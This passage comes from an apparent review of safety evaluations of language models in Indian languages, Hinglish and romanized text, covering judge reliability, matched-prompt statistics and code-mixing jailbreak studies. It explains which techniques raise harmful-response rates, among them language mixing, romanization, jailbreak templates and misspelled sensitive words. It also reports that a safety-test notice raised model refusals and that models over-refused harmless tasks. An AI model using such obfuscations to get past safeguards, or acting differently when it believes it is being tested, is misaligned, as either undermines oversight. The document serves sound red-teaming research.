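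Rules for checking answers have a similar bias. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) used exact match to score answers to questions about images, then had a judge model (a language model that scores another model's responses) recheck those marked wrong. Scores rose by about 4% in English and 12% in Hindi. The exact-match rule had evidently rejected more correct answers in Hindi, so it would have exaggerated the gap between the languages. *IndicJR* (2026) avoids judging free text by having models reply in a fixed format that a program can check.

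Native speakers can read unusual spellings and notice a threat that a literal translation would hide, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree or miss unsafe content. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, agreement between annotators was 0.67 (Cohen's kappa). In a human audit of 600 responses for *IndicJR*, both annotators at first missed unsafe content in 26. Human labels are the best standard available, but a tester should get at least two independent labels for each response in the checking sample and have a third person settle disagreements.

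Most large studies therefore use a judge model and check a sample of its labels by hand. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had GPT-4o label 60,000 responses in 12 languages, and humans checked 3,000 of the labels. Studies of code-mixed prompts have also used GPT-4o as the judge. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with native speakers who followed the same guidelines. Garg and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B and had a native speaker review 320 of its labels in each Indian language. The table gives the agreement between judge and humans as Cohen's kappa.

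| Language | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (four labels) | *IndicSafeEval* (safe or unsafe) | Garg and colleagues (refused or complied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Marathi | 0.65 | 0.81 | – |
| Tamil | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Kannada | 0.63 | – | 0.88 |
| Telugu | 0.63 | – | 0.56 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the judges differ and agreement is harder to reach with more labels. In *IndicSafeEval*, agreement for Hindi fell from 0.84 to 0.70 when the judge used a finer scale. Garg and colleagues' reviewers could also see the judge's label before deciding, which probably raised their agreement with it. Still, these figures are mostly higher than those from an earlier evaluation described in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), where a similar statistic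 averaged 0.49 when the judge compared two responses and 0.31 when it scored one at a time. Agreement in that evaluation was especially low for Bengali and Odia.

In Garg and colleagues' Telugu results, a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the first at 0.88, about as well as in the other languages, but the native speaker agreed with the first judge at only 0.56. In all 68 disagreements, the first judge recorded a refusal where the speaker saw compliance. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these, so the problem may be narrow. This one reviewer may also have been unusually strict. Still, agreement between two judge models can't replace a check by someone who speaks the language.

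A judge should also not be one of the models under test. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), a Singapore university study that includes Tamil and Singlish (a local variety of English), used GPT-4o mini both as a judge and as one of six models tested on hateful prompts. In the conversation task, GPT-4o mini's rate of hateful responses never exceeded 0.53%. That figure may be accurate, but a judge that fails to recognise some kind of abuse will probably miss it in its own replies.

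There is much less evidence on romanized text. *Script Gap* (2025) used a judge model to decide whether a medical system had understood patients' romanized messages, and compared its decisions with a human's on 20 messages per language. The two agreed on 95% of the Hindi messages, 80% of the Telugu and 75% of the Nepali. The kappa for Hindi was only 0.64. Given 95% agreement on 20 messages, this means the judge and the human both chose the common label for 18 messages, both chose the rarer label, presumably "not understood", for one, and disagreed on one. That is too few failures to estimate how often the judge misses them.

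Two changes to the judge's task should help. The first is to give the judge the English version of each matched prompt. The tester already knows what the prompt asks for and whether it is harmful, so the judge doesn't need to work this out from the Hinglish. France's testers made a similar change in the agent exercise, where judges had often misread malicious tasks as harmless. The second is to ask the judge separate yes-or-no questions about whether the reply addresses the request, declines it or gives harmful help, and use the answers to assign one of the four outcomes. Simpler questions would probably improve agreement.

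### The official joint exercises

Government AI safety institutes have measured judge reliability in two joint exercises that included Indian languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, February 2025) describes one of these exercises, and Vij and colleagues give the detailed results. The exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Telugu was the only Indian language tested.

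The judge and the human annotator disagreed on whether a response was acceptable in 15.0% of Telugu cases. Only Japanese had a higher rate, at 18.9%, and the English rate was no more than 5%. The disagreements usually arose because the judge accepted replies that began with a warning but went on to give harmful content. In one Telugu test, a model gave step-by-step help with a deceptive advertising campaign and added a short section on ethics, which the judge cited as its reason for accepting the reply. Only one person annotated the Telugu responses, so the 15.0% partly reflects that person's standards.

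A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, added Hindi and tested agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. It used two judges, a large closed model and a smaller open one whose developer lists only English as supported. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with human annotators on whether the agent passed.

| Judge and type of task | English | Hindi |
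|---|---|---|
| Large judge, fraud | 12% | 27% |
| Large judge, information leaks | 20% | 25% |
| Smaller judge, fraud | 16% | 44% |
| Smaller judge, information leaks | 34% | 52% |

In Telugu, both judges disagreed with humans in 35% to 40% of cases. These rates are not a fair guide to chatbot tests, because judging an agent means following a series of actions, which is harder than judging a chat reply. The difference between languages is more relevant to those tests. In one harmful task, human annotators found that the agents did the same thing in English and Telugu, but the smaller judge failed them in English and passed them in Telugu. Judges were generally more lenient than people in both exercises, so judge-only scores would tend to make models look safer than they are.

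Neither exercise tested romanized prompts as a separate form. The Hindi translators kept some English words, in Latin letters or spelled in Devanagari, but the results don't separate those prompts from the rest.

In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, run by the government agency IMDA, 54 specialists in linguistics, sociology and other fields, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, looked for cultural stereotypes in models' replies. They often needed only one prompt to elicit bias.

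### Comparing forms prompt by prompt

In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful requests, each written in both English and Hinglish, a model gives harmful responses to 20 of the English prompts (10%) and 38 of the Hinglish ones (19%). Because the prompts are matched, the tester can also count how often the two versions of a request lead to different results.

| | Harmful in Hinglish | Not harmful in Hinglish | Total |
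|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in English | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not harmful in English | 26 | 154 | 180 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The 12 requests that got harmful responses in both forms and the 154 that got them in neither don't affect the difference. Of the other 34, 26 got a harmful response only in one form and 8 only in the other, so the difference is (26 − 8) / 200 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

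McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 26 to 8 could easily be chance. Call the two counts b and c. If written form made no difference, each of the b + c requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. The expected value of b would then be (b + c)/2, with a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance between b and its expected value and dividing by the variance gives

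(b − (b + c)/2)² / ((b + c)/4) = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is (26 − 8)² / 34 = 324/34 ≈ 9.5. Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and values of 9.5 or more about 0.2% of the time, so written form very probably affected the labels.

The test doesn't show how large the gap is, so a report of the gap should include a confidence interval. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, where N is the number of requests. Here it is √(34 − 324/200) / 200 ≈ 0.028, which gives a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 14.6 points, so even with 200 requests the true gap could be small or quite large.

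The agent exercise published a real table of this kind for English and Korean. Agents passed 62 of the 239 matched cases in both languages, 50 only in English, 9 only in Korean, and 118 in neither. The pass rate was 17 points higher in English, and McNemar's statistic is about 28. But the statistic assumes that the cases are independent, and the exercise had only 156 tasks per language, so some tasks must appear twice, once for each of the two models.

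The same problem arises when a tester writes each Hinglish prompt in several spellings. Three spellings of 200 requests are not 600 independent prompts, because a request that fails in one spelling will often fail in the others. Garg and colleagues handled repeated versions of a request by keeping all the responses to it together in their analysis. They calculated confidence intervals by drawing random samples of the requests 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. They also tightened the threshold for significance because some of the 24 tests in each group would otherwise have looked significant by chance. A comparison of several written forms across several models needs the same adjustment.

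Prompt sets that only partly match cause a different problem. Hu and colleagues used a paired test to compare each language with English, but they had 2,563 conversation prompts in English and only 1,871 in Tamil, so at least 692 English prompts had no Tamil partner.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, the invented example assumes that every label is correct. If the judge makes more mistakes in Hinglish than in English, the observed gap will be wrong, and McNemar's test can't detect this because it uses the same labels.

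Two figures describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of the other responses that it correctly labels not harmful. The responses it labels harmful are therefore a mixture of those it caught and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

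true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that native speakers check a sample in each form and find a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 for English, and 0.75 and 0.95 for Hinglish. The corrected rates are then

- English: (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.87 ≈ 8%
- Hinglish: (0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%

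The gap grows from 9 to about 12 points. In Hinglish, 40 of the 200 responses were harmful. The judge caught 30 of them and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 160, which gives the 38 in the table.

The correction can also shrink a gap. If specificity for Hinglish were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected Hinglish rate would be about 14% and the gap about 6 points. Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the sensitivity of 0.75 came from a test in which the judge caught 30 of 40 harmful responses, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.60 to 0.86. With specificity at 0.95, the corrected Hinglish rate would then range from about 17% to 26% from this uncertainty alone. An interval for the corrected gap should come from resampling both the test prompts and the human-checked responses.

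Published agreement figures can't simply be put into the formula, because when few responses are unsafe, a judge can miss many of them and still have high overall agreement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 responses and found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe ones (8% of the sample) safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. If the judge flagged the same share of these 400 as of the full set (18.7%, or about 75), then it caught only about 60 of 93 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of about 65%. The checking sample therefore has to contain enough truly harmful responses in *each* written form, including some that the judge called safe. If testers oversample flagged responses to get enough harmful ones, they have to weight the results to correct for it.

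### What a test report should state

A report should give the counts for all four outcomes in each written form, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. A single pass rate is hard to interpret. In the agent exercise, the Korean team's pass rate combined refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones, so the team recommended a separate refusal rate. For each comparison, the report should also give the paired difference with its interval and the number of requests that changed outcome in each direction.

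The report should also identify the judge model and give its instructions, its sensitivity and specificity in each form, and the number of responses that native speakers checked. It should mention it if those speakers could see the judge's labels. The agent exercise kept the judges' labels out of the main annotation sheet after feedback from the previous round.

Reports should give the exact model version and test date because developers change models often. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but label the results "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell whether a newer version of either has improved. Reports should also give the length limit, the number of runs and any instructions that came before the prompt.

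Those instructions can change the result. Garg and colleagues found that telling a model it was in a safety test raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 points on average. Across the four models, the average refusal rate for these prompts rose from 77.8% to 88.3% in English and from 75.0% to 89.4% in the Indian languages, so English no longer had the higher rate. The notice also raised refusals of harmless prompts in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

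## Refusals when Hindi and English are mixed

Two studies from 2025 tested small language models on harmful requests in English and in Hinglish. In both, the models gave harmful responses more often in Hinglish, by 6 to 69 percentage points. Differences between the models account for part of this range, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers wrote the prompts and scored the responses.

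### Ten languages mixed with English

The largest increases are in a study by Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. The researchers started with English questions about ten cultures, written to draw out harmful replies, and made code-mixed versions in each culture's language, including Hindi and Bengali. In the Hindi prompts, they followed the matrix language frame, with Hindi supplying the grammar and about 60% of the words, and English the rest. This is heavy mixing, since a 60:40 split gives a CMI of 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40, compared with 12.5 for "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?"

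The generic set has 814 prompts on subjects such as extremism and political corruption. The culture-specific set has about 300, roughly 30 per culture, on local sensitivities such as caste discrimination. Three small open models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each response as harmful or not. The table gives the rates of harmful responses.

| Prompts and model | English, all ten cultures | Code-mixed, all ten | English, Hindi culture | Hinglish |
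|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Phi (4B) | 9.2% | 67.6% | 5.4% | 74.2% |
| Generic, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 39.2% | 65.3% |
| Generic, Mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 18.9% | 73.1% |
| Culture-specific, Phi (4B) | 36.6% | 68.7% | 45.0% | 72.2% |
| Culture-specific, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% |
| Culture-specific, Mistral-7B | 74.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

The increases are smaller on the culture-specific prompts, mainly because Llama and Mistral already gave harmful responses to about three quarters of these in English.

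This study uses "harmful" broadly. GPT-4o judged whether responses violated norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality, and several of the published prompts are questions that assume something insulting about a group. A model can fail on such a question just by accepting the assumption. This is less dangerous than giving instructions for an attack, and language mixing may not affect both kinds of failure equally.

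### Whether the prompts match

The percentages cast doubt on whether the English and mixed prompts are the same. With 74 prompts, each harmful response adds 1/74, or 1.35 points, and every English figure for the generic set is a multiple of this. For Hindi culture, 5.41%, 39.19% and 18.92% are 4, 29 and 14 out of 74. The Hinglish figures don't fit this pattern. Phi's 74.15% falls between 54 out of 74 (72.97%) and 55 out of 74 (74.32%), and no whole number out of 814 gives it either. The total of 814 is also puzzling, because it equals 11 × 74 but the paper lists only ten languages.

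The researchers probably didn't run the same 74 prompts once in each form. They may have used extra mixed prompts or left out some responses. If the mixed set contained more extreme questions, its harmful-response rate would be higher regardless of language. But a later part of the paper does pair English and mixed versions of the same questions, and reports that very few pairs produced a harmful response only in English. This suggests that mixing the languages does make harmful responses more likely.

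The larger gaps are also too big to be chance. If the two forms were separate samples of 74 prompts, Phi's 69-point gap on the generic prompts in Hindi would have a 95% margin of about ±11 points. Llama's 26-point gap would have a margin of about ±16 points, so its size would be much less certain. The culture-specific results for Hindi are even weaker evidence, because the English figures of 45%, 80% and 75% are consistent with a set of only 20 prompts.

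Even matched prompts would not have isolated the effect of mixing. The published Hindi examples are in Latin letters, so switching from English to Hinglish replaces most of the words with Hindi ones and introduces informal spelling along with the mixing. The study has no prompts in Hindi alone, in either script, so it covers only two of the five cells in the grid of written forms. The Latin spelling cannot be assumed to have made responses less safe, because *IndicJR*'s results for romanized text seem to show the opposite effect.

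The language of the reply may have changed too. The paper describes its comparisons as pairing code-mixed questions with code-mixed answers, and in a later experiment the researchers asked for code-mixed answers. If they also did this in the main test, that instruction alone could have affected refusals.

Errors by the judge can explain only part of the increase. Native speakers checked a sample of the mixed responses and disagreed with GPT-4o on 16.7% of the Hindi ones and 20.0% of the Bengali ones. Some of the disputed responses were probably borderline, since the speakers could answer "ambiguous" and GPT-4o could not. The paper doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms. If all the Hindi disagreements were false alarms, and the English labels were correct, Phi's Hinglish rate would still be about 57%, compared with 5% in English. Llama's increase would shrink from 26 points to about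 9.

The study also has smaller inconsistencies. A published prompt about Japanese culture is in Hinglish, which leaves some doubt about what the rows for other languages measured. In the text, Phi's average rises from 9.46% to 69.08%, but in the table it rises from 9.19% to 67.58%. The text also gives slightly larger increases than the table for the other two models. The researchers say that languages distant from English show some of the most dramatic changes, but Phi's largest increase was in German (from 8% to 84%), and Llama's two largest were in Russian and German. The study is still fairly good evidence that these three models were less safe in Hinglish, but poor evidence of the size of the difference.

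### A larger test in Hinglish

In *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested only Hindi mixed with English, but with many more prompts. They took 460 questions from three existing English sets, 20 from each of 23 categories. To make the mixed versions, they reworded each question as a hypothetical scenario and put some of its words into Hindi, partly by hand and partly by program. They ran every prompt at six temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) and averaged the results. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

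The table shows results without a jailbreak template, a ready-made set of instructions wrapped around a request to make a model ignore its safety training. The last column gives the share of Hinglish replies that addressed the request, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Hinglish | Relevant, Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 25% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 34% | 98% |
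| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% | 65% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 74% | 94% |

These models mostly understood the Hinglish prompts, so misunderstanding does not explain the failures. The increase is well beyond chance for three of the models. Mistral's increase of 6 points is borderline, since the 95% margin of error is about 6 points if the two forms are treated as separate samples.

This comparison also has weaknesses. GPT-4o mini judged all the models' responses, including its own. Making the mixed prompts involved rewording each question as a scenario, so if the English prompts kept their original wording, the increases include the effect of that rewording. As in Banerjee and colleagues' study, the Hindi in the mixed prompts was romanized, so the effect of mixing can't be separated from the effect of romanization. Neither study reports how often the models refused harmless Hinglish requests.

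Mistral-7B appears in both studies, possibly in different versions. In Hinglish, it answered 73% of Banerjee and colleagues' generic harmful prompts and 74% of Aswal and Jaiswal's. In English, it answered 19% and 68%. The measured effect of mixing is therefore 54 points in the first study and 6 in the second, mostly because the model refused far fewer of the English prompts in the second. A model that already answers most harmful prompts in English has less room for an increase in Hinglish. A safety report that gives only the increase would make Mistral look fairly robust in the second study, although it answered about three quarters of the harmful Hinglish prompts.

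The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from Gemma with one of the jailbreak templates. Plain English prompts also succeeded 99% of the time in that setup, so the figure is not evidence about the effect of mixing languages. Aswal and Jaiswal also tried misspelling sensitive words in the mixed prompts, which raised the harmful-response rate further for GPT-4o mini and Llama but lowered it for Gemma and Mistral.

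Llama gave harmful responses to 34% of the mixed prompts with no jailbreak template, but to at most 22% with any of the four templates. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that the safety training of Llama and GPT-4o mini reacts to the template before the language of the request. A tester who used only well-known jailbreak templates would have underestimated how often Llama gives harmful responses to Hinglish requests sent on their own, as an ordinary user would type them.

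### Do models overlook the harmful words?

Both studies looked for an explanation using integrated gradients, an attribution method that estimates how much each word in a prompt contributed to the response. The method gradually changes a neutral input into the real prompt and adds up how strongly the output reacts to each word along the way.

Banerjee and colleagues wanted to compare these scores between an English sentence and its mixed version. Raw scores can be on different scales, so they ranked the words in each sentence by importance and gave each word a rank-inverse score:

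RI(w) = 1 / rank of w

The most important word scores 1, the next 1/2, and the tenth 1/10. The saliency drift is the word's score in English minus the score of its counterpart in the mixed version:

ΔRI(w) = RI(w in English) − RI(w in the mixed version)

A positive drift means the word lost importance. If "kill" ranks first in "How do I kill this process?" and fourth in "Is process ko kaise kill karun?", its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A word that drops from tenth to fortieth has a drift of only 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075, so the measure depends mainly on the few top-ranked words.

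When a model replied safely to an English prompt but harmfully to the mixed version, the harmful words had lower importance scores in the mixed version. In one Hindi example, the word meaning "damage" had a raw score of 0.33, compared with 0.92 for its English counterpart. The score for "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41, even though the word stayed in English. The scores changed little when both replies were harmful or both were harmless. The researchers conclude that mixing stops the model from detecting harmful intent.

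But the lower scores could result from the harmful reply rather than explain it. The scores measure how much each word contributed to the reply the model gave. A refusal depends heavily on whatever made the request harmful, while a harmful answer also draws on the rest of the question, so the harmful words would score lower because the model had complied. This would also produce the pattern seen in all three groups, since the scores changed only where the type of reply changed.

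Aswal and Jaiswal partly avoided this problem by measuring how much each word contributed to one fixed safe reply, whichever version of the prompt the model received. In their published example with Llama, "hate" and "speech" were in English in both versions and kept high scores in the mixed one. This suggests that mixing alone doesn't hide such words, at least when they stay in English. But they chose prompts that Llama usually answered safely in ordinary Hinglish, so the example can't explain the cases where it didn't.

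Attribution scores can suggest which words to investigate. To show that a word's loss of importance caused a harmful reply, researchers would have to restore its importance and see whether the model then refused, or change the words and measure the effect.

Banerjee and colleagues translated some words in each English question, left the rest in English, and asked for a code-mixed answer. To choose the words, they scored the question's toxicity with a program, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much the score fell. In one experiment they translated the words that contributed most to the toxicity, and in another they translated words that contributed a moderate amount. To illustrate with a harmless question, the first experiment might turn "How do I kill this process?" into "How do I maarna this process?", and the second might turn it into "How do I kill this prakriya?"

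Mistral's harmful-response rate on fully mixed prompts averaged 72%. The rate was still 64% to 65% when the researchers translated only moderately toxic words, but much lower when they translated the most toxic ones. In Bengali, it fell from 64% for fully mixed prompts to 28% with one toxic word translated and 18% with two. In Spanish, it fell from 76% to 51% and then 39%. Translating more words made little further difference.

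These results fit poorly with the attribution analysis. Translating the words around the harmful ones did more damage than translating the harmful words themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if models fail because they overlook harmful words in another language. The researchers argue that the surrounding words help the model to recognise harm, so garbling them removes context it needs.

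That may be right, but the translations may also have made the questions milder. In one published Bengali example, "psychopaths" was replaced with a word that means "mad", and the other word chosen as most toxic was "avoid". A model will give fewer harmful answers to milder or nonsensical questions even if it is no better at refusing. The experiment also lacked a control in which the model received the original English question with a request for a code-mixed answer, so some of the 64% to 65% could be due to the answer's language.

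The researchers also conclude that translating the toxic words does not reduce safety, and suggest doing so as a defence. With two words translated, the rate in Bengali was 18%, close to the English rate of 20%, but in Spanish it was 39%, about twice the English rate of 19%.

### Mixing more languages, and mixing in speech

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, mixed many more languages in a single prompt. They gave GPT-4o each of the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages and told it to combine the versions. The resulting prompts contained about eight languages on average, with English making up 21% of the tokens. The ten languages included Bengali but not Hindi.

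Across the six models in the main results, the average harmful-response rate more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% for mixed prompts. This happened even though the models understood only about 74% of the mixed prompts, compared with 93% of the English ones. The paper describes the increase as 46.7% more successful attacks, but that figure seems to come from dividing the English average by the mixed one (14.2 / 30.4 = 0.467).

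Claude 3 Sonnet stood out, at 1.3% in English and 3.2% for the mixtures. Yoo and colleagues suspect that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it on these requests, most of which come from a dataset that Anthropic published. In any test that reuses public prompts, a model may refuse the mixed version of a request because it was trained on the original, and still answer a new request.

Few people mix eight languages in one prompt. In a separate experiment closer to ordinary mixing, Yoo and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B on prompts that combined two to ten languages. Even two languages raised the rate of harmful responses above that for single-language prompts. The rate rose further with more languages and with languages that had less training data. But only nine of the 45 possible pairs among the ten languages include English, so the two-language average reflects few prompts like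 Hinglish.

Within each model family tested, larger models gave fewer harmful responses and understood more of the prompts, so results from a 7B model probably exaggerate the problem in a much larger one. The mixed-language prompts produced fewer harmful responses when a language model translated the English requests than when people did. For example, GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate fell from 29.5% with human translations to 22.7% with a model's. The researchers think that the human translations contain slang and indirect wording, while a model's more formal translations are easier to recognise as harmful. A test set that a model translated into Hinglish could therefore make chatbots look safer than they are.

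In speech, mixing a language with English seems to have little effect on how often models respond harmfully. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models that accept audio on 100 harmful prompts, which were turned into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in every pair of these languages. The average harmful-response rate was 16.4% for a single language, 17.0% for English mixed with another language, and 20.9% for two languages other than English. Three of the nine models had a lower rate for mixtures with English than for single languages.

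Ceccatelli and colleagues tested no Indian language, and their single-language average includes four languages besides English, so 0.6 points is not the difference between plain English and mixed English. But they tested speech, so spelling could not affect the results, and all five languages have plenty of training data. The effect was small under these conditions, so in Hinglish the Hindi words or their spelling could matter more than the mixing itself.

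### Current frontier models

The two Hinglish studies tested only small models, which developers have since replaced. For the most capable current models, the closest evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Hindi.

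Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. On Anthropic's chat service, which adds a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused 0% of harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model's own behaviour.

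These figures are pooled, with no separate result for Hindi or Hinglish. If Hindi made up a seventh of the prompts and, in the unlikely extreme, every harmful response was in Hindi, the harmful-response rate for Hindi would be 7 × 5.33% ≈ 37% without the system prompt and 7 × 0.47% ≈ 3.3% with it. The 3.3% ceiling rules out a large weakness in Hindi on the chat service, but developers who build on the model without the system prompt could still face one. *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% and minimal differences between the same seven languages.

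In the pooled results, Fable 5.1 scored nearly two points below Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, a pattern that may also appear in Hinglish. Judges had trouble with such replies in the Telugu tests, so native speakers should check a sample of the Hinglish ones. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

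Other 2026 studies tested less capable models in Hindi and other Indian languages. Garg and colleagues found that four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters refused harmful prompts almost as often in Indian languages as in English, but their prompts were in native scripts. *IndicSafeEval* found much higher rates of harmful responses, averaging 70% to 78% for Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-4B and Sarvam-M. Its prompts used persuasion to get round refusals, so both results could be right. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tests in 12 languages included Claude Sonnet 4, but it too is several generations old.

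There is therefore little or no data on how often current frontier models refuse harmful requests in Hinglish, but it would not be hard to collect. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open testing framework, contains 50 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, and bilingual writers could add a Hinglish version of each. Fifty prompts would be enough to detect failures as frequent as those the 2025 studies reported, but could miss less frequent ones. A model that gave no harmful responses to the 50 prompts could still have a true harmful response rate as high as about 6%.

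The test would have to be much larger for a model that rarely fails. Suppose 3% of requests get a harmful response only in Hinglish and 1% only in English. A tester would need roughly 7.84 × (0.03 + 0.01) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 780 matched requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with McNemar's test. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

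## Refusals when the text is romanized

The Hinglish studies changed language and script together, so they can't isolate the effect of Latin letters. Two 2026 studies come closer to isolating it because they converted the same prompts from native script to Latin letters without translating them. In *IndicJR*, romanization cut the "jailbreak success rate" by almost half. But in *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that romanization made four of six models more likely to comply with harmful requests in Bengali. The two studies measure different things, and the *IndicJR* figure is weak evidence about harmful requests.

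### Harmless tasks in adversarial wording

*IndicJR* tests 12 models on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. The models include GPT-4o, Grok-4, several Llama models and the Indian model Sarvam 1 Base. In the structured track, a model has to answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read, and give a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) with a short justification. In the free-text track, it can answer in any form. Programs score the answers in both tracks with fixed rules and word lists for each language.

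| Kind of prompt | Structured track | Free-text track |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task in adversarial wording | 37,236 | 2,400 |
| Plain harmless task | 3,600 | 120 |
| Plain harmful request | 1,800 | 60 |

Harmless tasks in adversarial wording make up 88% of the prompts. The researchers wrote them by surrounding Wikipedia passages with wording that people use to get round refusals, such as role-play or a demand for a particular output format.

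The romanization test used prompts from the structured track, converted to Latin letters with AI4Bharat's transliteration software. It also included "mixed" versions that combine lines in native script with lines in Latin letters. These versions mix scripts rather than languages, so they do not test Hinglish.

The average success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 in the mixed versions. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, by 0.23 in Tamil to 0.43 in Urdu. The change varied much more between models than between languages. The rate fell by 0.64 for Gemma 2 9B and by 0.09 for GPT-4o, and hardly changed for Qwen 1.5 7B and Sarvam.

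### What counts as a jailbreak

In the structured track, an attack succeeds if the model's decision is "comply" or its reply contains unsafe content. Because the wrapped tasks are harmless, nearly every successful attack gets the model to agree to something harmless. In one published example, an Odia passage explains that a door closes an entrance and protects a house. The model agreed to the task, and its justification was that the text describes geography and population. The rules count this as a successful jailbreak, although the reply is harmless and the model seems not to have understood the passage.

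Harmless tasks are safer to publish, and a model that lets adversarial wording override its instructions on a harmless task might also do so on a harmful one, so there is a case for testing with them. But the researchers would have to show that the two behaviors are correlated. In the free-text track, models answered between 93% and 100% of the harmless tasks wrapped in adversarial wording, which the paper presents as near-total jailbreak success. In terms of the four outcomes, most of these replies are probably what the user wanted.

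The drop under romanization therefore means that models agreed to fewer *harmless* tasks. Some of these refusals may be reasonable responses to manipulative wording. But the structured format causes many refusals by itself. GPT-4o refused 65% of the plain harmless tasks in the structured track and none in the free-text track.

The romanization comparison did not include the plain harmful requests. The paper's introduction mentions a dangerous request in Odia that several models answered when it was written in native script but often refused when it was written in Latin letters. This is a single example, and the introduction gives no counts for it.

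For plain harmful requests in the structured track, the paper reports leakage, the share of replies that contain a term from a list of unsafe words or a marker string planted in the prompt. The rate was about 0.02 or less for ten models, 0.12 for Qwen 1.5 7B and 0.39 for Sarvam. No reply contained the marker, so the word list alone produced these figures. A refusal that names a dangerous substance could count as leakage, while a harmful answer that uses none of the listed words would not. A model that gives only a decision and a short justification also has little room for harmful detail. Sarvam followed this format in only 19% of its answers to the wrapped tasks, so it probably wrote more free text that could include a listed word. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of safety, and Sarvam's 0.39 does not measure how often its responses were harmful.

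The free-text track has only five harmful requests per language. The share of replies without a refusal ranged from 12% for GPT-4o (about 7 of 60) to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B (about 13 of 60). The 95% intervals are roughly 6–22% and 13–34%, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Replies without a refusal phrase might also be safe help or nonsense rather than harmful answers.

The human audit doesn't fill this gap, because all 600 audited responses came from the wrapped harmless tasks. Its labelling guide counts refusing a harmless request as unsafe, so the 26 "unsafe" responses that both annotators at first missed may have been unnecessary refusals.

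### Tokenization, confusion or broken format

The researchers attribute the drop largely to tokenization. A model may split a romanized word with an unusual spelling into fragments it has rarely seen together, and so process the word less well. As evidence, they cite correlations between the change in success rate and both the share of Latin letters (about 0.31) and bytes per character (about −0.32).

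The share of Latin letters and the number of bytes per character are probably almost the same measurement, because a Latin letter takes one byte of storage and a letter in most Indian scripts takes three. The number of tokens per character measures tokenization more directly, but its correlation with the change in success rate was only 0.09 to 0.10, which accounts for around 1% of the variation. The sign of the Latin-letter correlation seems to mean that the success rate fell less where the share of Latin letters rose more, whereas a simple tokenization account would predict a larger fall.

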